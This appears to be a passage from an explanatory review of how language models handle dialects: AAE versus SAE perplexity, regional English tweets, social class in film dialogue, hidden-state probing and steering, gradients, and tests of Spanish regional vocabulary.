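The gap between AAE and SAE is larger. Yang computed the loss of nine base models (models without post-training) on the 1,200 paired reasoning problems. The models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, had 1 to 12 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. All nine had a higher loss on AAE than on SAE, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token and about 0.56 on average.

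A gap in loss converts into a ratio of perplexities:

$$\ell_{\text{AAE}} - \ell_{\text{SAE}} = 0.56 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{AAE}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{SAE}}} = e^{0.56} \approx 1.75$$

Each token of the AAE version is therefore on average about 1.75 times less probable than a token of the SAE version, with ratios from 1.6 to 1.9 for individual models. This is a geometric mean, so a typical AAE text may contain many tokens that are as easy to predict as in SAE and a few that are far harder. The gap is also consistent across problems. In every model, the average difference in loss is more than twice the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, about 98% of the problems would have a higher loss in AAE.

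The 0.56 is not directly comparable with the 0.19 to 0.42 for British spelling, because Nayeem and Rafiei changed one word in a very short sentence, whereas an AAE version can differ from its SAE counterpart in many places. Yang also did not restrict the comparison to pairs with equal token counts, so the extra tokens AAE usually needs may hide part of the gap.

To judge how disruptive the dialect was, Yang corrupted SAE texts by swapping, dropping, inserting or capitalising letters. These changes raised the models' uncertainty about the next token by 0.22 nats on average, while AAE raised it by 0.29. So by this measure the models responded to a grammatical variety of English much as they did to typing errors. But the measure doesn't distinguish between grammar, respelling and noise as causes of a high loss.

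Dialect may not account for all of the 0.56. The SAE problems come from popular benchmarks that circulate widely online, so the models' training data may include some of them word for word. That would lower the loss on the SAE versions and widen the gap. The problems are also formal exercises, which even people who speak AAE at home might normally write in SAE. A model could assign a low probability to an AAE mathematics problem partly because such texts are rare, and predict an AAE conversation better. Yang's tweets, with SAE versions written by people, are closer to everyday use, but rewriting a tweet in SAE usually tidies up its spelling and tone as well.

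Even a carefully written sentence pair depends on the writer's choice of words. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) illustrates this in translation with invented scores for a Spanish sentence that has two equally good English versions. Model A looks better than model B with one version and worse with the other. Similarly, in English, "She be singing" could become "She usually sings", "She's always singing" or "She sings a lot", and each would have a different loss. Across 1,200 pairs, accidental choices should more or less cancel out, but a habit, such as always choosing the plainest SAE wording, would not.

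### Topic, spelling and informality

Parallel texts are expensive to make and exist for few varieties, so most comparisons of places and social groups use whatever people in each group wrote and average the model's perplexity on it. This allows much larger samples from real speakers, but it mixes dialect with everything else that differs between the groups.

Topic is one such difference. Tweets from India may mention cricketers and state politicians whose names are rare in a model's training data, even when the grammar is ordinary. Spelling is another. Forms like "runnin" and "2nite" are improbable and break into several tokens, and people who write them may be reflecting their pronunciation, saving time or joking. Informality also raises perplexity in every variety, because a model trained largely on edited prose predicts slang and abbreviations poorly. If the people in one group are younger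 or write more casually than those in another, their posts will have higher perplexity even if both groups speak the same dialect.

Some text is harder to predict for any model. Posts full of greetings and set phrases have low perplexity, and posts full of jokes and arguments have high perplexity, even for a model trained on exactly the right variety. For example, the BILMA models for Chile, Colombia, Uruguay, Venezuela and the United States all filled blanks more accurately in tweets from Spain than in tweets from their own country. Since these models were trained on local tweets, the most likely reason is that the tweets from Spain were easier to predict. We should therefore not expect even a perfectly balanced model to have equal perplexity across varieties.

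### Perplexity by place

Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, made the most ambitious attempt to control for topic. They gathered English-language tweets posted within 25 kilometres of 927 airports in 130 countries and built more than 86,000 samples from them. Each sample has 250 tweets, one for each of 250 fixed keywords. The keywords are words common everywhere, such as "money", "school", "always" and "talking". The team then measured the perplexity of each sample under three sizes each of Facebook's OPT and the BigScience project's BLOOM, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

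The scores are standardised for each model, so a score of 0 is the model's average across samples and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. Lower scores mean the model predicts the text better.

| Country | OPT (2.7 billion parameters) | BLOOM (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
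| China | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Netherlands | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |

The United States has the best score in both columns, and South and South-East Asia the worst. Larger models show the same pattern. Within the OPT family, scores from models of different sizes correlate at 0.93 or above, and most correlations between OPT and BLOOM are in the upper 0.80s. Dunn and colleagues also split the samples from 153 well-covered places by date, and the two halves differed significantly in only about 3% of the places.

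In some countries, average scores differ widely from place to place. Their standard deviation is 0.19 across 26 places in the United Kingdom and 0.22 across 15 in Australia, but 1.29 across 54 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia. India's standard deviation is larger than the gap between its average and the world average, so a single score for "Indian English" would describe few Indian cities well. Rich countries tend to be more uniform, but Ireland (1.16) is nearly as varied as India, and Nigeria (0.27) is nearly as uniform as Australia. Part of this variation may come from places with few samples, whose averages are less reliable.

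Dunn and colleagues did not find an explanation for the regional differences in perplexity. Perplexity had no clear relation to a country's population or income, or to the amount of international air travel through a place. The history of English in a country accounted for the differences only in part. Perplexity is low in countries where settlers brought the language, such as Canada and Australia, but several countries where people learn English as a foreign language have lower perplexity than former colonies such as India. BLOOM predicts English tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia more easily than those from Australia.

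That last result suggests that the scores measure something besides dialect. Few Mongolians use English among themselves, and English tweets from near Ulaanbaatar airport probably come from travellers, foreign residents and institutions, many of them writing fairly standard English. In India, Malaysia and the Philippines, people use English every day and freely mix it with Hindi, Malay or Tagalog, and a mostly English tweet can pass a language filter with several words from those languages in it. The keywords control only one word per tweet. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may reflect local names as well as language.

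OPT and BLOOM had different training data, so they interpret the agreement between the two as a sign that both families fail to generalise from some populations to others. But the models would also agree if some populations' posts were simply harder to predict. Both causes are probably at work. Code-mixing and foreign visitors can explain little of the advantage of the United States over Britain and Australia, which fits well with the counts of training text. For Asia, the study shows that these models predict local posts poorly, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the variety of English.

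### AAE and the size of the model

In 2021 DeepMind tested whether larger models would close the gap in perplexity between dialects, using its Gopher family, which ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The test used tweets that earlier researchers had classified as aligned with either African American English or the English of white Americans. Perplexity was higher on the African American English tweets at every model size. As the models grew, it fell for both sets at roughly the same rate.

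If perplexity falls at the same rate on both sets, the difference between them shrinks but the ratio stays the same. For example, a drop from 100 to 50 on the African American tweets and from 60 to 30 on the other set cuts the difference from 40 to 20, but leaves the ratio at 1.67 and the gap in loss at 0.51 nats. Tokens in the African American tweets are, on average, still as improbable relative to those in the other set as before, so by this measure increasing model size did not narrow the gap.

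The tweets were not parallel, so topic, spelling and informality could all have contributed to the gap in Gopher's results. Yang's results make it harder to attribute the whole gap to these factors, because the paired reasoning problems hold the topic fixed and still show a gap in every model, regardless of size. But Yang's largest model for this test had only 12 billion parameters. Gopher was much bigger but is now five years old, so neither result shows how the largest current models behave.

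How well a model predicts a writer's words can depend on the writer's age and sex as well as race. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that Zhang and colleagues (2021) found models best at predicting words written by young white men and worst at predicting those written by young non-white men. A comparison by race alone would average over such differences.

### Social class

Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), in *Classist Tools*, tested whether perplexity also depends on social class. Few people publish their class along with their writing, and collecting such data raises privacy problems, so the researchers turned to fiction. They took 95,000 lines from 19 films and television series, labelled each title by the class, race and country of its main characters, and computed the perplexity of every line of at least five tokens under Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B.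 For the series they counted as American, the averages were:

| Class of main characters | Black characters | White characters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 329 | 275 |
| Low and middle | no figure | 343 |
| Middle | no figure | 229 |
| Middle and upper | 260 | 206 |
| Upper | no figure | 302 |

Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that lower class goes with higher perplexity, but the table only partly supports this. Perplexity is lower for middle-class characters than for lower-class ones, and higher for Black characters than for white characters of similar class. However, the white upper-class lines have higher perplexity than the white lower-class ones. The white upper-class lines all come from one comedy, *Arrested Development*, whose dialogue is full of wordplay, and the Black middle- and upper-class lines all come from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. With so few titles, the effect of class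 cannot be separated from the effect of a particular script. The significance tests do not solve this, because they treat thousands of lines as independent, although lines from one series share writers, plot and slang.

The researchers averaged the perplexities of single lines. This also makes the figures unstable, because a few very improbable lines can dominate the mean. For example, two lines with losses of 4 and 7 have perplexities of 55 and 1,097, which average 576, but averaging the losses first gives a perplexity of 245. In the data for all the titles, the standard deviations are about two to three times the means, as happens when some lines have extreme perplexities.

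Screenwriters may also give working-class characters more dialect than real speakers use, or the wrong kind. Cercas Curry and colleagues chose highly rated series to limit this problem and point to *The Wire*, which linguists have praised for its authenticity. They could not separate the lines by character, so a wealthy lawyer's speech in a series about poor families counts as lower-class.

Perplexity did not differ significantly between British and American titles. This conflicts less than it seems to with Nayeem and Rafiei's result, because a model can consistently prefer American spelling and still predict British conversation about as well. The regional spelling makes up a large part of "The word is colour", but only an occasional word in a page of dialogue differs between the two standards, and the effect of those words is many times smaller than the variation between scripts.

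## What hidden states and gradients show

Loss depends only on the probabilities a model produces at the end of its computation. To see how a model handles dialect before that point, researchers compare its hidden states for different texts. They also calculate how training on a text would change the model's *weights* (its parameters).

Both methods need a way to compare long lists of numbers. The usual one is *cosine similarity*, which for two lists $u$ and $v$ is

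$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the result, because it depends only on direction.

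### Spanish words in different countries

The simplest representation of a word is a *word embedding*, a fixed list of numbers. A program learns each list from the words that tend to occur near that word, so words with similar surroundings get similar lists. A word's hidden state changes with the sentence it appears in.

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño trained separate embeddings for 24 countries on their Spanish web corpus, CEREAL, taking each page's country from its web address. Their project site, *el Corpus del Español REAL*, illustrates the results with words for corn. In the Mexican embeddings, *elote* is close to *tamales* and *esquites*, two dishes made with corn, and to vegetables such as *calabaza* (squash). In the Chilean embeddings, *choclo* is close only to other vegetables.

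The researchers then used the embeddings to match English words with Spanish ones, and checked the matches against word lists for each country. Embeddings trained on data from the same country as the list were the most accurate, even though the embeddings trained on all the countries together had more data.

Some of the differences are cultural. In the embeddings for both Spain and Mexico, flowers have more pleasant associations than insects, but the contrast is stronger for Spain, perhaps because some insects are food in Mexico. Embeddings cannot separate cultural differences like this one from differences in the Spanish itself.

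*When Elote, Choclo and Mazorca are not the Same* (España-Bonet, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the countries' embeddings differ in overall shape and built a family tree of varieties from the differences. The strongest feature behind the tree was *voseo*, the use of *vos* instead of *tú* for "you", which is standard in Argentina and common in much of Central America. This is a sensible result for a method that was given no grammatical information. Distances between small countries are less reliable, though, because the amount of text varies so much. The embeddings cover about 597,000 words for Spain, 31,000 for Panama and fewer than 2,000 for Equatorial Guinea.

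*From FusHa to Folk* (2026) compares a masked model trained on Modern Standard Arabic, the written standard of the Arab countries, with models trained on dialects. The similarity of their internal structure stays below 0.8, where 1 means identical, even when both models process the same sentences. The paper concludes that each kind of model misses nuances of the other variety, but also finds that differences in training data size may explain part of the gap. Two separately trained models of the same dialect would also score below 1.

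### Two versions of a text in one model

A chatbot uses one set of weights for every variety, so it is more relevant to ask how a single model represents two versions of the same text. Yang first checked that the versions had similar meanings, using EmbeddingGemma, a small Google model that turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A program had converted SAE passages into five dialects, and for each dialect the average similarity to the originals was above 0.98. The average was 0.92 for AAE tweets and their SAE rewrites, while unrelated texts scored 0.41.

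Yang also compared the SAE texts with translations and with copies containing typing errors. On the converted passages, every dialect scored higher than all of these. On the tweets, AAE scored higher than the translations (0.53 to 0.87) and a copy missing 15% of its characters (0.84), but slightly lower than copies with 5% of the characters replaced or with extra characters added (about 0.95).

Yang uses these scores to check that the pairs do not differ grossly in meaning, and they do make such differences unlikely. The scores cannot show that a model gets finer differences in meaning right, because a conversion rule may change only a few words of a passage, which by itself keeps the similarity high. "She be singing" would probably also score close to "She is singing", though their meanings differ.

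Yang then examined the hidden states of the nine models from the loss comparison, both before and after post-training. At each layer, Yang averaged the hidden states over a text's tokens and computed the similarity between the SAE version and the other version. The similarity starts low because the tokens differ, rises quickly in the middle layers and falls again near the output. This suggests that the middle layers mostly represent meaning, while the last layers are used to predict the next word, which depends on the variety.

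But translations and misspelled copies follow the same curve, so the curve is not specific to dialect. Similarity to SAE also does not predict performance. At the last layer, dialect texts were closer to SAE than ten of the eleven other kinds of altered text, yet AAE lowered the models' accuracy on reasoning problems more than typing errors or translation did.

High similarity also does not show which variety's hidden states shift toward the other's. Arabic dialects share a script and much of their vocabulary with Modern Standard Arabic, so their hidden states will overlap with those of the standard even if the model does not convert one into the other. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) therefore examines whether the hidden state of a dialect sentence aligns better with its own dialect or with a competitor such as MSA. Yang's curves show that AAE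 and SAE versions come close together in the middle layers, but do not show that the model turns AAE into SAE there.

### Probes

Even when two hidden states are very similar, a consistent small difference may give the dialect away. Researchers look for one with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Yang used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight of its own and converts the total into a probability:

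$$P(\text{AAE} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Yang fitted only $w$ and $b$ on four-fifths of the texts, leaving the language model unchanged, and tested on the remaining fifth. Yang repeated this so that every text was in the test set once.

The hidden states came from the point where a model answers a reasoning problem. In all nine models, the probe identified the problem's dialect with at least 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden states therefore still contain information about the dialect after the model has processed the whole question.

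The probe may have relied on layout or punctuation as well as dialect, if the SAE and AAE problems differed in those ways. Yang corrected many small errors of spelling, punctuation and grammar in the SAE problems, and AAE speakers rewrote the problems to make the AAE versions.

Every probe has a more basic limit, which is that a classifier may extract the dialect from a hidden state even if the model does not use it. A probe could reach the same 99% score on a model that solved both versions of every problem equally well.

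### Changing the hidden states

Researchers can test whether a model uses information in its hidden states by altering those states and checking whether the output changes, a method called *steering*. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies steering to six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using AAE tweets paired with SAE versions. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs through each model and subtracted the SAE hidden state from the AAE one. They called the average difference at each layer a "dialect direction".

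To find the layers that matter most, they next added random noise to the AAE features in a separate set of tweets, which disrupted the model's processing of those features. They then restored the original hidden state at one layer and position at a time and measured how much this raised the probability of an AAE continuation relative to an SAE one. Finally, they added the dialect direction at the four layers with the largest effect while the model was running, without any training.

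Each model then chose between an AAE and an SAE continuation of a text in AAE. Without steering, the models picked AAE 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised this by 18 to 24 points, to between 50% and 66%. When the text was in SAE, steering changed their choices by less than three points. The difference between the hidden states therefore affects which words a model prefers, and a probe could not have shown that.

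The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier test in the same paper, on a different selection of tweets, Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63% of the time without steering, more often than it did with steering in the later test. The direction may also mix dialect with informality. The AAE texts are real tweets, but another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the SAE versions and may also have tidied them up.

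*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dialect is concentrated in a few individual units of a model or spread across many. The researchers used two Arabic models, ALLaM and Fanar, and parallel sentences in standard Arabic and several dialects. They looked for *neurons*, single units inside a layer, that were often active for some dialects and rarely for the rest. These made up less than 1% of the units searched. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets for different dialects overlapped by 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, but they overlapped with the set for standard Arabic by only 0.09 and 0.14. So the sharpest division in both models is between standard Arabic and the dialects as a group.

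The researchers then steered the models by either making the selected neurons two to four times as active or adding the average difference between dialect and standard hidden states, as in the AAE study. They scored each answer by multiplying the probability that it is dialectal by the probability that it is in the right dialect. With prompts in Egyptian Arabic, ALLaM's score rose from 0.31 to 0.47 with the amplified neurons and to 0.51 with the added difference.

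With prompts in standard Arabic, amplifying the neurons scored zero, while adding the direction produced some Egyptian, with scores of 0.22 for ALLaM and 0.06 for Fanar. Elozeiri and colleagues attribute this to the neurons accounting for only 5% to 21% of the dialect direction. Most of what distinguishes a dialect is spread over units that are not specific to it.

The two methods also locate dialect in different layers. The neurons cluster in the last layers, with about 70% of ALLaM's in three of its 32 layers, but adding the direction worked best in the middle of Fanar, around layers 19 to 24 of 42. The layer where dialect is easiest to detect may therefore not be the best layer for changing it. Native annotators found Fanar's steered Moroccan Arabic more authentic than its ordinary output but less fluent and coherent.

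### Is the tokenizer to blame?

None of this explains what causes the gaps between AAE and SAE. An obvious possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits AAE into more pieces. Yang tested this by having nine post-trained models process both versions of each reasoning problem one character at a time, which they can do because their vocabularies already include single characters. If the usual splitting caused the gaps, they should shrink when both versions are split the same way.

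The gap in accuracy widened in five models and narrowed in four. Uncertainty about the next token was higher for AAE in 93% of the pairs under both ways of splitting. The probe's accuracy fell to 86% in the smallest Gemma model but stayed above 97% in seven of the nine models.

Yang says in the introduction that the change narrowed the gap in uncertainty about the input, but in the detailed results that gap changed in different directions in different models. Either way, the gap in accuracy remained. Nayeem and Rafiei likewise found a gap in losses for British spelling, even between sentences with equal numbers of tokens.

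The experiment rules out the tokenizer as the main immediate cause, but the tokenizer may still have contributed during training. All nine models learned from text split by the usual tokenizer. If they learned less from AAE because it was split awkwardly, changing the splits afterwards would not repair that. Only retraining could test this, and Yang trained no models.

### Gradients

Yang approached training indirectly, through *gradients*. The gradient of a text $x$, written $g(x)$, is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on that text would rise if the weight increased slightly. A training step moves all the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. If the step has size $\eta$, its effect on the loss of some other text $y$ is approximately

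$$\Delta \ell(y) \approx -\eta \, g(x) \cdot g(y) = -\eta \, \lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(y) \rVert \, \cos\big(g(x), g(y)\big)$$

When the gradients for two texts have high cosine similarity, learning from one text also helps the model predict the other. A negative value would mean learning from one makes the other harder to predict.

A gradient for a model with billions of weights is too long to store for every text, so Yang compressed each one to 8,192 numbers with a method that roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. The table shows how similar the gradient of an SAE reasoning problem is to the gradient of another text, averaged over nine base models.

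| Text compared with the SAE problem | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem, random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem, random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem, alternating capitals | 0.29 |

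By this measure, rewriting a problem in AAE changes its gradient about as much as deleting 15% of its characters. The gradient of the AAE version is also less similar to the original's than that of an unrelated SAE problem. Yang concludes that AAE content is harder for the models to learn from than unrelated SAE content.

The comparison with unrelated problems cannot support such a strong conclusion. Replacing one character in twenty also lowers a problem's gradient similarity to the original below the 0.57 baseline, although the altered problem is obviously closer in content to the original than a different problem is. The baseline must therefore reflect something besides content, probably the benchmark's shared format. All the problems are multiple-choice, and the planning problems repeat the same instruction about the order of steps, so two unrelated problems may have similar gradients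 largely because of this shared wording. A better baseline would pair an SAE problem with the AAE version of a different problem. If that similarity were well below 0.35, it would show that shared content still affects the gradients.

The cosine similarity for AAE is also positive, so according to the formula, training on the SAE version of a problem should make its AAE version easier to predict. If all gradients were equally long, the improvement would be about three-fifths of that for an unrelated SAE problem (0.35 divided by 0.57). AAE texts have higher loss, so their gradients may well be longer, which would increase the improvement. Cosine similarity does not depend on gradient length, so it does not measure how much a model learns from AAE.

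Yang also checked whether the gradients diverged only on difficult problems. The average similarity was 0.348 for problems that a model solved in both versions and 0.354 for the rest, which suggests that difficulty hardly matters. However, the correlation between similarity and success differed between models. It was −0.13 in one Qwen model and +0.19 in another.

All these gradients come from models that had already finished pretraining, so they show how further training on an AAE text would change a model, not how AAE texts affected it when it was first trained on them. A model trained on little AAE would probably have unusual gradients for it, so the divergence may just as easily be a result of the skew in the training data as a cause of the performance gap.

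## Questioning models about regional usage

Outside researchers can question the most widely used chatbots but cannot examine their hidden states, because most companies keep their models' weights private. Dialectologists have long studied regional vocabulary by asking people in different places what they call a thing, and researchers have adapted this method to language models. They tell the model that it comes from a particular country, ask which word or phrase it would use, and compare the answer with what linguists have recorded there. Naming the country gives the question a right answer, unlike the sentences that revealed BERTIN's preference for words from Spain.

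### Thirty questions about seven areas

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues gave nine models 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 about grammar and 10 about vocabulary. Each model answered all of them seven times, each time in the role of a native Spanish speaker from a different area. One question offered "Llegas tarde, vístete y corre" (You're late, get dressed and run) and the same sentence with *córrele* instead of *corre*. The expected answer was *córrele* for speakers from Mexico or Central America and *corre* for speakers from the other areas.

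A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer cost the fraction of the options that were right. If that fraction is $p$, a model that guesses at random expects to earn

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot p = p^2$$

points per question. With one right option out of two, that is 0.25 points, so a model that knows nothing about Spanish dialects still scores above zero. The table gives averages over the nine models, with GPT-4o, the best of them, in the last column.

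| Area | Points (of 30) | Correct answers (of 30) | GPT-4o's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20.2 | 22.7 | 29 |
| Río de la Plata (Argentina and its neighbours) | 11.7 | 15.9 | 28 |
| Chile | 11.7 | 16.6 | 24 |
| Mainland Caribbean | 9.9 | 15.4 | 22 |
| Antilles | 8.7 | 13.6 | 21 |
| Mexico and Central America | 8.6 | 14.8 | 21 |
| Andes | 8.2 | 13.7 | 21 |

Every model did best in the role of a speaker from Spain. The ranking of the other areas is much less certain, and it changes if one counts correct answers instead of points. Some of the point totals also look wrong. Llama 3.2 3B has 12.35 points for the Antilles with only 10 correct answers, although no question is worth more than one point.

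Some of the expected answers are debatable too. Answering as Spaniards, eight of the nine models preferred *esta agua* (this water), the form that grammar books prescribe, to *este agua*, which the researchers expected because it is common in Spain. Answering as Andean speakers, none of the nine chose *habas* as the word for the common bean. The researchers expected it because it was the most frequent word in a web corpus, but *habas* are normally broad beans, a different species, so the models may have been right not to choose it.

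Mayor-Rocher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between an area's average score and the amount of text from that area in CEREAL, the Spanish web corpus. Most of this correlation comes from Spain, which has a far higher score and far more text than the other areas. Among the other six areas, the correlation is only about 0.4. Mexico and Central America have roughly seven times as much text as the Antilles and about the same score.

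### The VARILEX database

Thirty questions are too few to compare individual countries. Kawasaki instead used VARILEX, a database of regional vocabulary that the linguist Hiroto Ueda began in the 1990s. Its makers sent questionnaires to 61 cities, according to Heidelberg University's project page, HCIAS's *Research Project VARIACIÓN LÉXICA EN ESPAÑOL DEL MUNDO (VARILEX-R)*. The surveys ran from 1993 to 2005, and researchers from all the countries checked the results in 2015, according to *Estratos de distanciamento léxico en español* (Moreno Fernández and Weckesser, 2025). The version Kawasaki used has 934 concepts and 9,057 words for them. For each of 21 countries (counting Puerto Rico as one), local linguists marked every word as either predominant or marginal, counting absent words as marginal.

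A country can have several predominant words for the same thing. Ueda (2013), in *Dialectometría en el proyecto «Varilex»*, quotes a Spanish newspaper report from 1910 that uses *automóvil*, *coche* and *auto* within a few lines. Spaniards later settled on *coche*, but in Argentina all three are still predominant. A good test of regional usage therefore has to allow for more than one right answer.

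Kawasaki questioned ten models in two formats. In the yes/no format, Kawasaki told the model which country it came from and asked whether it usually used a certain word for a certain thing. Each country had 242 questions about predominant words and 242 about marginal ones, for a total of 10,164 across all countries. In the multiple-choice format, which had 16,637 questions, the model chose the words it would usually use from all those recorded for a thing.

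### Models that always say no, or yes

Kawasaki scored the yes/no answers with *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the fraction of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and *recall* is the fraction of predominant words to which the model says yes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The share of "yes" answers in the table is derived from the published precision and recall. Half the words were predominant, so a perfect model would answer "yes" 50% of the time.

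| Model | "Yes" answers (%) | Correct answers (%) | F1 | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 70 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 60 | 67 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46 | 66 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4 | 52 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 52 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 51 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 30B | 64 | 59 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 57 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
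| Ministral 3 8B | 88 | 53 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 54 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes to about 88 of the 10,164 questions, and roughly two-thirds of those were about Spain. For 15 countries it did not answer yes for any predominant word. Ministral 3 8B answered yes 88% of the time, and its accuracy was barely above 50%, yet its F1 is the third highest. A program that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, which is better than eight of the ten models. F1 on these questions therefore depends heavily on how readily a model answers yes, and it is a poor measure of regional knowledge unless accuracy is also considered.

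Models also tend to say "no" to questions that are not about dialect. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models legal texts to classify, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes/no question. In English, the models chose the label corresponding to "no" 31% to 203% more often with the yes/no wording. Mistral Small 24B, which almost always said "no" to Kawasaki, had the largest increase. When Braun asked the models whether they *disagreed*, four of the five still answered "no" more often, so they seem to favour the word "no" rather than disagreement.

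That explanation is incomplete. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish and did not test Spanish. GPT-4o leaned towards "no" in English but answered Kawasaki's questions fairly evenly. The wording may also matter, because Kawasaki asks what the model itself usually says, and a chatbot trained not to pose as a person might therefore answer "no".

F1 understates the knowledge of some of the models that kept answering "no". Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 4 12B all scored higher on the multiple-choice questions than Ministral 3 8B.

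### Scoring a set of words

A multiple-choice answer can be partly right, so Kawasaki compared the set of words the model chose with the set of predominant words. The *Jaccard coefficient* $J$ is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. But a model that ticks many boxes will get some right by chance. If there are $N$ options, $s$ of them are predominant and the model picks $t$ at random, it will hit $st/N$ of them on average. Kawasaki uses this to estimate the chance value of $J$, written $E$, and rescales the score so that chance is 0 and a perfect answer is 1:

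$$E \approx \frac{st/N}{s+t-st/N}, \qquad J_{\text{adj}} = \frac{J-E}{1-E}$$

Take the word for "car" in Argentina. VARILEX lists six options (*auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*), of which *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* are predominant there, so $N = 6$ and $s = 3$. Suppose the model answers "auto, coche". Both words are right and one is missing, so $J = 2/3$. A random pair would contain $3 \times 2/6 = 1$ predominant word on average, which gives $E = 1/(3+2-1) = 0.25$. The adjusted score is $(0.67-0.25)/0.75 = 0.56$. Other answers score as follows:

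| Answer for Argentina | $J$ | Expected by chance | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto, automóvil, coche | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| auto, coche | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| coche | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| all six words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| carro | 0 | 0.14 | −0.17, counted as 0 |

Without the adjustment, ticking every box would score higher than answering "coche". The formula for $E$ is an approximation. The exact chance value for a pair is 0.28, which would lower the score for "auto, coche" from 0.56 to 0.53. Because Kawasaki counts negative scores as zero, random answers average somewhat more than zero. A simple rule that always ticks the first few options scores 0.137, which is the baseline for comparing the models.

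### Spain, Chile and Equatorial Guinea

Spain has the highest score for eight of the ten models in the yes/no format and for nine in multiple choice. In multiple choice, the models average 0.38 for Spain, 0.33 for Argentina and 0.30 for Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony in Africa. Chile has the lowest score for every model, between 0.125 and 0.152, which is about what the simple rule achieves across all countries.

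Equatorial Guinea ranks third in multiple choice but last on average in the yes/no format. Kawasaki suggests that models have seen very little text from the country, which makes it hard to judge a word in isolation, but that they can choose well from a list because Equatorial Guinea shares much of its vocabulary with Spain. Dialect research supports the point about shared vocabulary. Moreno Fernández and Weckesser analysed 196 VARILEX concepts and found that the two countries form a single lexical area, so a model that gave the answers for Spain would do fairly well. The last place in the yes/no format is due more to some models' tendency to answer no. Three of the models that mostly answer no score exactly zero for Equatorial Guinea, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite both score higher for it than they do on average.

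Kawasaki tested two possible reasons for the gaps between countries. One was the amount of digital text from each country, measured by the logarithm of its token count in CEREAL. The other was *lexical distance* from Spain, which is one minus the Jaccard coefficient between a country's predominant words and Spain's. For each model and format, Kawasaki fitted the equation

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{text} + \beta_2 \times \text{distance}$$

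to the 21 countries, after putting both factors on the same scale so that the sizes of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were comparable. The amount of text generally had the larger coefficient in the yes/no format, and distance in multiple choice.

Kawasaki's explanation is that the formats require different things. To judge a single word, a model must have been trained on text that links it to the country, which is more likely with more text. In multiple choice, the words are given and the model must tell which belong to which country. A model whose associations lean towards Spain will do worse the more a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's.

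This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. With only 21 countries, a few can determine the result, and Spain is extreme on both factors and usually has the best score. The importance of text in the yes/no format may also partly reflect which countries a model tends to answer yes for. The equation fitted best for the models with the lowest scores, most of which tend to answer no. Gemma 4 12B, for example, has an F1 of 0.55 for Spain, 0.44 for Colombia and 0.26 for Mexico, but less than 0.05 for 14 countries.

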